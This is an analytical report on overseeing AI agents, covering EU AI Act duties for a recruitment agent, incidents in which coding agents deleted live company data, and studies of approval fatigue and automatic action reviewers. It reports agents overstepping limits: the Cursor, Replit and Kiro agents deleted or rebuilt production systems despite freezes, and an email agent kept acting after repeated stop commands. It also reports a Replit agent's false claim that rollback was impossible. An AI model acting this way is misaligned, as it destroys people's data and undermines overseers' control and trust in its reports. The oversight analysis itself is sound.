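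The rejection is the step that a person must be able to understand and reverse, and there is little time to reverse it. Once the employer has filled the twelve posts, it can do little more than apologize. Holding all the rejection emails until the interviews are over would keep the decision reversible, but applicants would have to wait. If someone presses the stop button partway through, the agent may have rejected 600 applicants and left 540 without an answer, and the Act doesn't say what a safe state would be in hiring. It would be reasonable to keep every application open until a person has decided what to do.

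Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each rejection, so under the AI Act the recruiter could be on the loop. The article requires human confirmation only for remote biometric identification, where two people must generally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Data protection law is stricter. *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) among the rules that a recruitment agent triggers. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, and the GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

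Reviewing 1,140 rejections at three minutes each takes 57 hours. A recruiter who clicked through them all in two hours would spend about six seconds on each, yet the employer could still record that a person had approved every one. The Commission recognises this problem in its employment examples, which include a background-check tool whose output heavily influences who advances, even though human review is formally part of the process.

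Awareness of automation bias is also easier to document than to achieve. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes Article 14 by what overseers should be able to do, such as overriding a decision when necessary. A certificate from a training course is weak evidence of that ability, and the employer would learn more by planting a few wrong rejections in the queue and seeing whether the overseer overrides them.

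Under Article 26, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so a junior recruiter who isn't allowed to overturn a rejection would not qualify. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the employer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and tell applicants about its use. It must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months could be too short if a hiring round takes four months and a rejected applicant complains some time later.

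If the employer has reason to think that the agent presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. Singapore's voluntary framework recommends that deployers prepare a way to take an agent offline, whereas Article 26 requires them to suspend its use in these circumstances. The Act doesn't set how many reviewers to employ or how many decisions to check. Deployers remain free to organise their own staff, so it leaves open many of the same numbers as IMDA's framework.

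### Reporting a serious incident

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The provider must file a formal report with the national regulator (the market surveillance authority) in the country where the incident happened. Serious incidents include deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Act's definition, which the European Commission (2025) quotes in its draft guidance on reporting, includes harm that a system causes indirectly.

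The deadlines on the European Commission's *Article 73* page run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious incidents in general | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| A widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

These deadlines are outer limits. In general, the provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

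One misread degree is probably not a serious incident. But if the agent failed to recognise most foreign degrees, it may have discriminated against hundreds of applicants, and the provider could have 15 days to report it. The limit could be two days if this happened in several countries and amounted to a widespread infringement. Because each rejection looks ordinary by itself, an employer that never compares rejection rates may not become aware of the pattern, in which case the deadline would not start.

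Article 73 also protects evidence about the causes of a failure. The provider must investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The rule covers only the AI system, so an employer could still rewrite its review procedure in the meantime and lose evidence about the human part of the failure.

### Later dates and unfinished standards

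The employer has time to prepare, because the high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems such as recruitment agents, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems as 2 December 2027. For AI in products under EU product law, the date is now 2 August 2028.

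The reporting duty in Article 73 starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk start later, so the duty will probably not apply to any system until December 2027.

The Act also exempts systems that reach the market before a cut-off date, unless their design later changes significantly. Providers of agents often replace the underlying model, so many agents could lose this exemption if a new model counts as a significant change.

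Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A system that follows a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Commission requested these standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management.

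Human oversight now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. Older commentary points to prEN 18229-1, which originally covered logging, transparency and human oversight. By May 2026, when CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) went out for comment, the title of prEN 18229-1 had become "Part 1: Logging". The German standards institute, DIN, published prEN 18229-3 on 7 August, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 October as the end of the public enquiry.

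StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the oversight draft as requirements and guidance mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The draft could help the provider design the recruiter's screen, but it may be less useful to an employer deciding how many recruiters it needs.

The catalogue entry for CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), a draft on AI system logging, lists a publication date of 14 June 2027, less than six months before the recruitment duties begin. The international bodies ISO and IEC have also been developing ISO/IEC 42105, guidance on human oversight of AI systems. Following it would not by itself give a provider the presumption of compliance, which comes only from harmonised European standards. Until the EU publishes a harmonised standard on oversight, providers have to argue that they comply based on the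 wording of Article 14.

### Chains of agents and the single reviewer

The wording of Article 14 suits some systems better than others. Much of it seems to assume that a system produces an output and a person then reviews it. The overseer interprets "the output" and may disregard or reverse it. The biometric rule, under which two people check one match, fits this assumption.

An agent may instead divide the job among other agents. In the hiring round, one agent could copy details from the CVs, another score those details and a third write the emails. For the Manila graduate, the scoring agent receives only a record with an empty degree field, and it correctly applies the employer's rule that engineers need a degree. The recruiter sees a low score with a clear explanation that is consistent with the record. The error happened when the first agent copied the CV, and nobody was checking that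 step.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue more broadly that the Act tacitly assumes that people can draw a boundary around a system when it is deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable and that each company has a clear role. They conclude that the Act's approach to oversight appears ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. If three companies supplied the three recruitment agents, each might know only its own part, and duties that rely on providers' disclosures might not give anyone a view of the whole chain.

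Article 14 is somewhat broader than this objection suggests. It also requires that people can monitor the system's operation and intervene in it, and it ties oversight measures to the level of autonomy. Since the Commission's draft treats the three agents as one system, a provider couldn't defend an unmonitored copying step by calling it a separate product.

If the agents take 30 steps for each applicant, 1,200 applications produce 36,000 steps. Showing a recruiter every step would satisfy a literal reading of the monitoring duty but make the missing degree harder to find. The objection is therefore strongest as a point about limited human attention, a problem that redrafting Article 14 would not solve.

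### Limits outside the model

Human oversight can arguably include more than a person reading outputs. Article 14 of the EU AI Act allows measures built into the system by the provider, carried out by the deployer, or both. A spending cap on a refund agent's credential is one such measure. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues for enforcing minimum privileges outside the generative model, although it derives this mainly from the Act's cybersecurity requirements. It also warns that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, could lead an agent to evade oversight. Limits enforced outside the model, such as one in an email system, don't depend on the agent's cooperation.

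The employer's email system could block any rejection that a person hasn't released and cap the number sent per day. The database could block a rejection for a missing qualification until someone has opened the original CV. This last limit would have saved the Manila graduate from rejection, and it works however many agents are in the chain because every rejection passes through the same database.

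The reply is convincing for actions such as sending an email or making a payment, where software can recognise what it should block, but much less so for judgements. Nothing limits the unfairness of rejecting a job applicant in the way that a £100 cap limits the cost of a wrong refund. Suppose the scoring agent gives slightly lower marks to applicants who took a career break. Every score is in the permitted range and every email goes to the right person, so no limit is triggered. The employer could find the problem only by comparing results across many applicants.

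External limits also leave part of Article 14 unmet. They can stop an agent and keep its actions reversible, but they don't help anyone interpret a score or understand the system's weaknesses. They also shift much of the oversight to whoever sets the limits, before anyone applies. Article 26's requirement of competence and authority ought to cover that person too, since an engineer who sets a threshold may affect more applicants than the recruiter who reviews the queue.

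A workable arrangement would combine the limits with selective review. If 150 of the 1,140 rejections cite a missing qualification, a recruiter could review all of those CVs and a random 100 of the rest, which would take twelve and a half hours at three minutes each. The employer would compare rejection rates before releasing any emails. This arrangement rests on a defensible reading of Article 14 and provides better oversight than six seconds per case. However, no person would have read the other 890 rejections, so the employer would have to rely on an exception in Article 22 of the GDPR for those.

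## Coding agents that deleted live company data

Coding agents write software and run commands on the systems that host it. Three incidents show what can happen without effective limits outside the model. In two, an agent deleted a company's live database. In the third, an agent at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, reportedly deleted and rebuilt part of a live service.

### PocketOS, April 2026

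PocketOS makes the software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database, a coding agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a version of the system used for testing. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

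The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required an access token, which serves a program as a password, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave authority over the whole Railway account. The volume held the live database. Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, deleted the volume in nine seconds on a single request, without asking for confirmation.

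Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they appeared to be gone too. The newest other copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer clients were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them.

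Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on social media within ten minutes of the deletion. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell PocketOS whether it could recover the data. By Sunday the data was back. Cooper said the restoration took 30 minutes once Railway had connected with Crane, according to Leib's (2026) ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway had kept separate "disaster backups" at another site. Abdelwahab explains in Railway's published reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard. Most of the lost weekend therefore went on finding out that recovery was possible, so escalation failed as much as storage did.

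Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be limited. Crane wrote that every token had full powers and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. According to Abdelwahab, Railway already offered tokens limited to one project or even one environment, but its process for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. A project token might not have protected PocketOS's data. Customers' web domains usually point to the live system, so a token for managing them would probably have needed access to the live environment, where the database was. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains, and none of the three kinds Abdelwahab describes is limited in that way.

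The missing undo was easier to fix. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, while the API deleted them at once, and this difference was documented. In *Postgress volume lost*, a help-forum thread about a volume that another customer lost on 13 April, a Railway employee explained that the 48 hours applied only to the dashboard. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the delay to the API (Railway, *Undoable volume deletes*, 2026) and also delayed the deletion of backups. The delay would have let PocketOS recover its volume, because it noticed the deletion immediately, but a company closed for a long weekend might not notice within 48 hours.

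Railway also encourages customers to connect agents through a service with short-lived credentials and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab writes that this makes it impossible for an agent "to go rogue", but that can only be true if the agent has no other access to Railway, and PocketOS's agent had access through a token in a file.

ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib's report includes no reply from either. Crane points out that Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive commands and a Plan Mode that limits the agent to reading until the user approves its plan. In December 2025, a Cursor employee had acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode's enforcement. Crane doesn't say whether Plan Mode was on during the staging task, so it is unclear whether it failed or was never active.

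### Replit, July 2025

Nine months earlier, an agent from Replit had deleted a customer's live database after the customer told it not to change anything. Replit lets people build software by describing what they want in ordinary language. The customer was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. He had spent more than 100 hours over nine days building an app with Replit.

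Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system. SaaStr says the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the project's instruction file also prohibited changes without explicit permission. When the database appeared to be empty, the agent ran a command on it despite the freeze, and SaaStr lost the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The test version and the live app used the same database, which SaaStr hadn't realised, so the agent didn't need to find a credential to reach the live data.

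The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier state, was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and it worked. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, already described a rollback that covered database changes. SaaStr calls the agent's answer a lie but also reports that the agent had no access to that documentation, so the answer may have been a mistake. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin considered both explanations.

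Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised automatic separation of test and live databases, better rollbacks and a planning-only mode for the agent. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. Lemkin had tried to impose another freeze on 20 July and failed, according to a news report stored by the AI Incident Database.

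Replit's current documentation describes a stronger protection, under which the agent cannot modify the live database and reads live data from a read-only copy. If a customer removes a live database by mistake, Replit can restore it within seven days. Full separation took time, however, as some older apps that customers had made by copying other apps continued to share databases until Replit shut those databases down on 8 June 2026.

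The agent can still affect live data indirectly. If it deletes a column from the test database, publishing the app applies that deletion to the live database. Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a trial run on a copy and waits for the user's approval. Its documentation warns that users will lose the data in a renamed column if they don't confirm that the change is a rename. The protection therefore depends on how carefully the user reviews the changes, and approval fatigue can weaken it.

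### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

The AWS incident caused an outage, but neither Amazon nor its critics report any lost data. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter said the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage lasted 13 hours and affected Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in mainland China.

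Amazon's public rebuttal attributed the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Amazon says a role, meaning a set of permissions, had the wrong settings, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which draws on the same newspaper report, adds that Amazon's AI tools had operator-level permissions and that AWS did not require peer review at the time. Amazon now requires peer review for access to live systems.

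The newspaper also reported a second outage involving AI tools. In its rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the denial was about which part of the company was affected.

### The missing safeguards

| Safeguard | PocketOS | Replit | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test and live systems | Present, but one token reached both | Missing: one shared database | No help, because the task was on the live system |
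| Narrow credentials | Missing: a token for domains could delete volumes | Missing: the agent could write to live data | Missing: the role was misconfigured |
| Confirmation before deletion | Missing from the API | Only a written instruction | Engineers reportedly let the agent act without intervention |
| Independent backups | Railway had them, but PocketOS didn't know | Rollback worked, despite what the agent wrote | Not reported |
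| Second reviewer | None reported | None reported | Not mandatory until afterwards |

A backup is independent if whatever destroys the original can't also destroy the copy. Railway's volume backups weren't independent because they were stored in the same place as the data. A copy in another building wouldn't be independent either if the same token could delete both. PocketOS could have kept a nightly copy with a different provider, under a credential that no agent could reach. It would then have lost at most a day of bookings even if Railway had recovered nothing.

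Someone also has to know that the backup exists and how to restore it. For a time, both Crane and Lemkin had reason to believe their data was gone when it wasn't. A company can avoid this by rehearsing a restoration and writing down the steps, so that nobody has to rely on the agent's answer in an emergency.

### Why a permission is stronger than an instruction

Lemkin's freeze and Crane's project rules were both instructions. The model receives an instruction such as "do not change anything" as text, along with the task, the code and any error messages, and has to apply it again each time it chooses an action. A permission, like the £100 limit on the refund agent's credential, is enforced outside the model, so the database rejects a forbidden request regardless of why the agent made it.

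A small failure rate becomes serious over a long job. If an agent obeys an instruction 99.9 percent of the time when it applies, and each occasion is independent, the chance of at least one breach in 1,000 occasions is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. Repeating the instruction may raise the rate of obedience, but Lemkin's eleven warnings did not prevent a breach. A read-only credential stops the agent from changing live data, however many times it tries.

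Agents also have to interpret their instructions. When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks versions of code. Most developers would see that the purpose of the rule extended to deleting a Railway volume, even though that is not a git command. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. If so, even a clear rule against touching live data might not have stopped it, because it had misidentified the data.

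Crane presents this explanation as a written confession, but IMDA's caution about models' written reasoning applies to it too. The sequence of commands is better evidence and is enough to support Crane's conclusion that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing."

Permissions can also fail. They have to cover every credential the agent can reach, including forgotten ones, and people can set them wrongly, as someone at AWS did. Even narrow permissions can allow equivalent harm, since a credential that can't delete a database may still be able to overwrite every row in it. And an agent that maintains live systems needs some power to change them. Instructions are still useful there, for example to tell the agent to choose a small repair over a complete rebuild, but a deployer shouldn't count on them to prevent a loss it can't accept.

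### User error or the agent's choice

The outage happened because Kiro's role had overly broad permissions and because Kiro chose a fix that took the service down when other fixes were possible. Either a narrower role or a better choice would have prevented it. Amazon is therefore right that the role was misconfigured, but the facts don't support its claim that the cause was "user error, not AI."

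In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, AWS cost consultant Corey Quinn (2026) accuses Amazon of blaming its engineers to protect a product. Amazon sells Kiro, which gives it a reason to prefer that explanation. Quinn also objects that mandatory peer review needs experienced staff, and Amazon has been laying off thousands of people. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that AWS never published its internal report on the cause. Outsiders therefore can't check what the engineers asked Kiro to do or what alternatives it had.

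A similar argument followed outages on Amazon's retail site in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes one outage in which an engineer acted on inaccurate advice that an AI agent had taken from an old internal wiki. Amazon maintained that the cause was unrelated to AI. But Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before a meeting about the outages.

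The blame at PocketOS is spread more widely. Crane holds Cursor and Railway responsible and put off the question of how much the model was to blame. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to a decision to give an agent access to the live system, but Crane says PocketOS had assigned the agent to staging and it gained access through the stray token. A reply to sungkhum in the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* faults PocketOS for leaving the token in a random file. That criticism is fair, even if Crane didn't know how powerful the token was. PocketOS also chose to rely on backups whose weakness Railway had documented.

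At AWS, a person with the same access would quite possibly have done the same as the agent. Deleting and recreating an environment is a normal way to repair cloud systems, and a tired engineer could do it to the wrong one. In the PocketOS case, a developer might well mistake a live volume for a test volume, but it is harder to imagine one trying to get past a login problem by searching unrelated files for a token and then deleting a disk without checking what was on it. At Replit, an employee who had received eleven warnings would almost certainly have left the database alone.

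Abdelwahab argues more generally that people usually know why they are running a command, understand what "production" means, and tend to stop and ask for help after a mistake, while agents are more likely to carry on and make things worse. The PocketOS and Replit incidents partly fit this account, but it is Railway's impression of its own users, and the hosting company has an interest in where the blame falls. A proper comparison would require giving developers and agents the same tasks and access, then counting the deletions. None of the companies has published one, though researchers have begun to measure how often agents exceed their authority.

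Agents can run commands much faster than people, so even an equally careful agent would make destructive mistakes more often. For example, a developer who runs 20 commands a day and makes one destructive mistake in every 10,000 would make one about every two working years. An agent with the same error rate that runs 2,000 commands a day would make one about every five days. Access that is tolerable for a person may therefore be unsafe for an equally careful agent.

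### Failures without a count of uneventful runs

These incidents show how an agent can destroy live data, but not how often it happens. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Without the total number of agent runs, we can't calculate a rate from these cases. It would be about one in 5,300 if there were a million runs, but one in 5.3 million if there were a billion. Cyera also has a commercial reason to look for failures, because it sells security products for AI agents.

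Newer cases have the same limitation. Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had confused a live environment with a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describe further losses. More capable models have evidently not ended such accidents, but deletions per run could still have fallen sharply while the number of runs grew.

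Publicity also distorts the sample. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views, and Lemkin already had an audience. A company that quietly restores its data from a backup has little reason to tell anyone, and an attempted deletion that permissions block isn't news. Published cases will therefore tend to involve missing safeguards, even if most deployers have good ones. They show which safeguard would have stopped a particular deletion, but not how much damage that safeguard prevents across all deployments. Companies also conceal failures, which can bias the sample in the opposite direction. The public learned of the Kiro outage two months later, from anonymous sources.

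Incident catalogues can add their own errors. *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary that attributes at least two AWS outages to "unauthorized changes" by Kiro. But the newspaper's sources said engineers had allowed the agent to make changes, and Amazon denies that the second outage was at AWS. Anyone using such entries to measure how often agents exceed their authority would count this disputed case as two clear ones.

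Hosting companies could supply some of the missing numbers. Railway now holds deleted volumes for 48 hours, so it could publish how many volumes its customers delete through the API each month and how many they restore. Some customers would restore a volume only because they changed their minds, and Railway can't always tell an agent from an ordinary script. But unlike collections of incidents, the figures would include deletions that went as intended.

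## How people supervise coding agents in daily use

Anthropic runs the coding agent Claude Code, so it can see that agent's uneventful sessions, which incident reports leave out. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyses millions of interactions. The data include whole sessions from Claude Code and a sample of 998,481 separate tool calls from the public API, which other companies use to build agents on Anthropic's models.

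Anthropic was studying its own product, and it gains commercially if people trust its agents with more freedom. Claude also classified the sessions, because privacy limits prevented staff from reading them. Counts such as how often a user pressed stop are therefore more reliable than judgements such as how complex a task was.

### Approvals, interruptions and questions

Anthropic measured the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then fell somewhat. These figures predate models such as Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic now promotes for work lasting hours.

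The growth was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic infers from this that models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. But a long run doesn't show that the work was good. Anthropic has better evidence from its own staff, whose success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, those users work for the company that makes the tool, and the models improved over the same months.

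Anthropic concludes that as Claude Code users gain experience, they move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced users.

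That may be right, but the comparison is partly between different people. It covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. Many people who disliked the tool had presumably stopped using it by then.

The most common reason for interrupting Claude was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is that the agent was about to do harm, although some corrections may have prevented harm.

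Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), and 11 percent of its stops were to get approval before acting. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary or badly timed. An agent's questions also do little to prevent mistakes it doesn't recognise, like the PocketOS agent's guess that it was deleting only test data.

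Among the API tool calls, 73 percent appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, and 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks to 67 percent on the most complex. The true levels of human involvement are probably lower, because Claude sometimes identified it where there was none.

### How approval prompts and automatic review work

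In manual mode, Claude Code's harness holds each command or file change until the user approves or rejects it. Users can also choose to have file edits accepted automatically or to review a plan first. According to Anthropic's documentation, a rule that forbids an action applies in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts.

People rarely refuse a coding agent's requests for permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the company put the figure at 97 percent. It attributes the high acceptance rate largely to approval fatigue. Many users had also found ways to see fewer prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of active command-line users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive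 sessions started with permission checks off.

In early 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews an agent's actions in place of the user. It did so in response to incidents with unsupervised agents recorded in its internal log. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster.

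Reading files and editing them inside the project need no review. Most other actions go to a reviewer that sees the user's messages and the agent's requested actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't influence it. A fast check flags doubtful actions, and a slower check reasons through them. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person decides.

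Anthropic published these error rates for the complete reviewer:

| Test | Number of actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from staff sessions | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |

The 17 percent is the most relevant figure for everyday use, but it represents only nine missed actions in a sample of 52, which is consistent with a true rate from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic warned that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement" for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

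In August, Anthropic nevertheless made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans, arguing that few people review carefully. It had paid 1,053 professional testers to work in an artificial coding environment, where one approval prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6 percent). The automatic reviewer blocked 937 (89 percent), including all but six of those the testers refused.

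The testers weren't working on their own code and had no live data to lose, so engineers protecting their own company's database would probably do better. The commands were also obvious, so they were an easier test for software than the 52 real cases. The difference is still large enough that ordinary clicking through prompts looks like weak protection. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

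### What an approval rate leaves out

A high approval rate does not by itself show that a reviewer is careless. Suppose an agent requests 1,000 actions, of which 10 are out of bounds, and a reviewer approves 930. The 70 refusals could include all 10 out-of-bounds actions or none of them.

| Reviewer | Bad actions refused | Harmless actions refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive but overcautious | 10 of 10 | 60 | 93% |
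| Refuses at random | About 1 of 10 | About 69 | 93% |
| Objects only to coding style | 0 of 10 | 70 | 93% |
| Software with Anthropic's 0.4% and 17% error rates | About 8 of 10 | About 4 | About 99% |

A perfect reviewer would approve 990 of the 1,000 actions, or 99 percent. The rise in the approval rate among Claude Code's users from 93 to 97 percent is therefore as ambiguous as the override rates in Singapore's framework. Interpreting it would require knowing which requests were bad.

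*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which the bad actions were known in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

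Participants who had to approve every action allowed 96 of 238 out-of-bounds requests, or 40 percent. For a second group, an AI model handled some actions itself and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven out-of-bounds actions, but participants still approved 46 percent of them. An automatic reviewer that leaves the decision to a person is therefore limited by that person's judgement.

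A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending and deletion. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67 percent of the out-of-bounds actions they were asked about. Participants in all three groups reported high levels of control, so a supervisor's sense of control is poor evidence of actual control.

Not every approval in Yan's experiment was a mistake. In the group that reviewed everything, 88 percent let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which the user hadn't requested but might well appreciate. The experiment also put nobody's money or messages at risk. The results are more convincing for actions such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet, which 35 percent of the same group approved.

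### Whether supervision wears down the supervisor

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people review poorly partly because of the work of supervising itself: "oversight degrades the overseer". Routine approvals wear down a person's attention during a session. Over a longer period, people also lose practice, as Bainbridge described, and become less able to judge the work.

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris described an "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people who switch from doing a task to watching a machine do it become less aware of what is happening. Besides automation bias, reviewers are prone to anchoring, so they are more likely to agree with a suggestion if they see it before forming their own view. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a 2025 study suggesting that doctors who perform colonoscopies may lose skill after working with AI. That study was observational, so other changes in the clinics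 could have contributed.

Anthropic's tester experiment offers some support for the short-term effect. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Some of the drop may have occurred because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. The experiment didn't test whether months of supervising agents make an engineer worse at engineering.

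Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train models, tired reviewers may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. The next model would produce more of them, and reviewers would look even less closely. This is plausible, but it is a prediction that they did not test in a deployed agent.

Their proposed remedies fall into six groups:

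- **Friction:** reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's proposal.
- **Decision design:** the agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents it for review as a whole.
- **Monitoring:** the deployer tracks review times and plants known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.
- **Training:** people regularly do the underlying task without AI.
- **Scheduling:** reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks.
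- **Role design:** the person who approves an action doesn't benefit from its approval.

Planted errors are the most useful of these for measurement because they show directly what a reviewer misses. Airport security already tests screeners by inserting images of threats into X-ray scans of bags. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use such monitoring for surveillance, and that people may learn to improve their scores without supervising any better. For example, a reviewer judged on time spent could leave each request open for longer. Users may also dislike systems that make them think harder.

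Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine user only has to judge a result, whereas someone supervising an agent has to authorise actions while keeping track of a changing plan. The second is that clearer explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that reading an explanation takes the same attention that fatigue reduces. The third is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such models, and that training on the approvals of inattentive people could make matters worse.

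Automatic review challenges the position of Mitchell and colleagues more than any of these. They recommend machine checks for properties that don't require judgement, but Anthropic's reviewer judges what a user intended, and it did far better than people in the tester experiment. This weakens the case for protecting human attention across every routine command. The case is stronger for the few decisions that the software passes to a person, although someone who rarely has to decide may be out of practice.

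### The inbox that Summer Yue couldn't protect

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent running on OpenClaw to review her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting messages anyway. Screenshots reproduced by Willison (2026) show Yue asking what it was doing at 6:00 pm, then telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 while it kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was running on.

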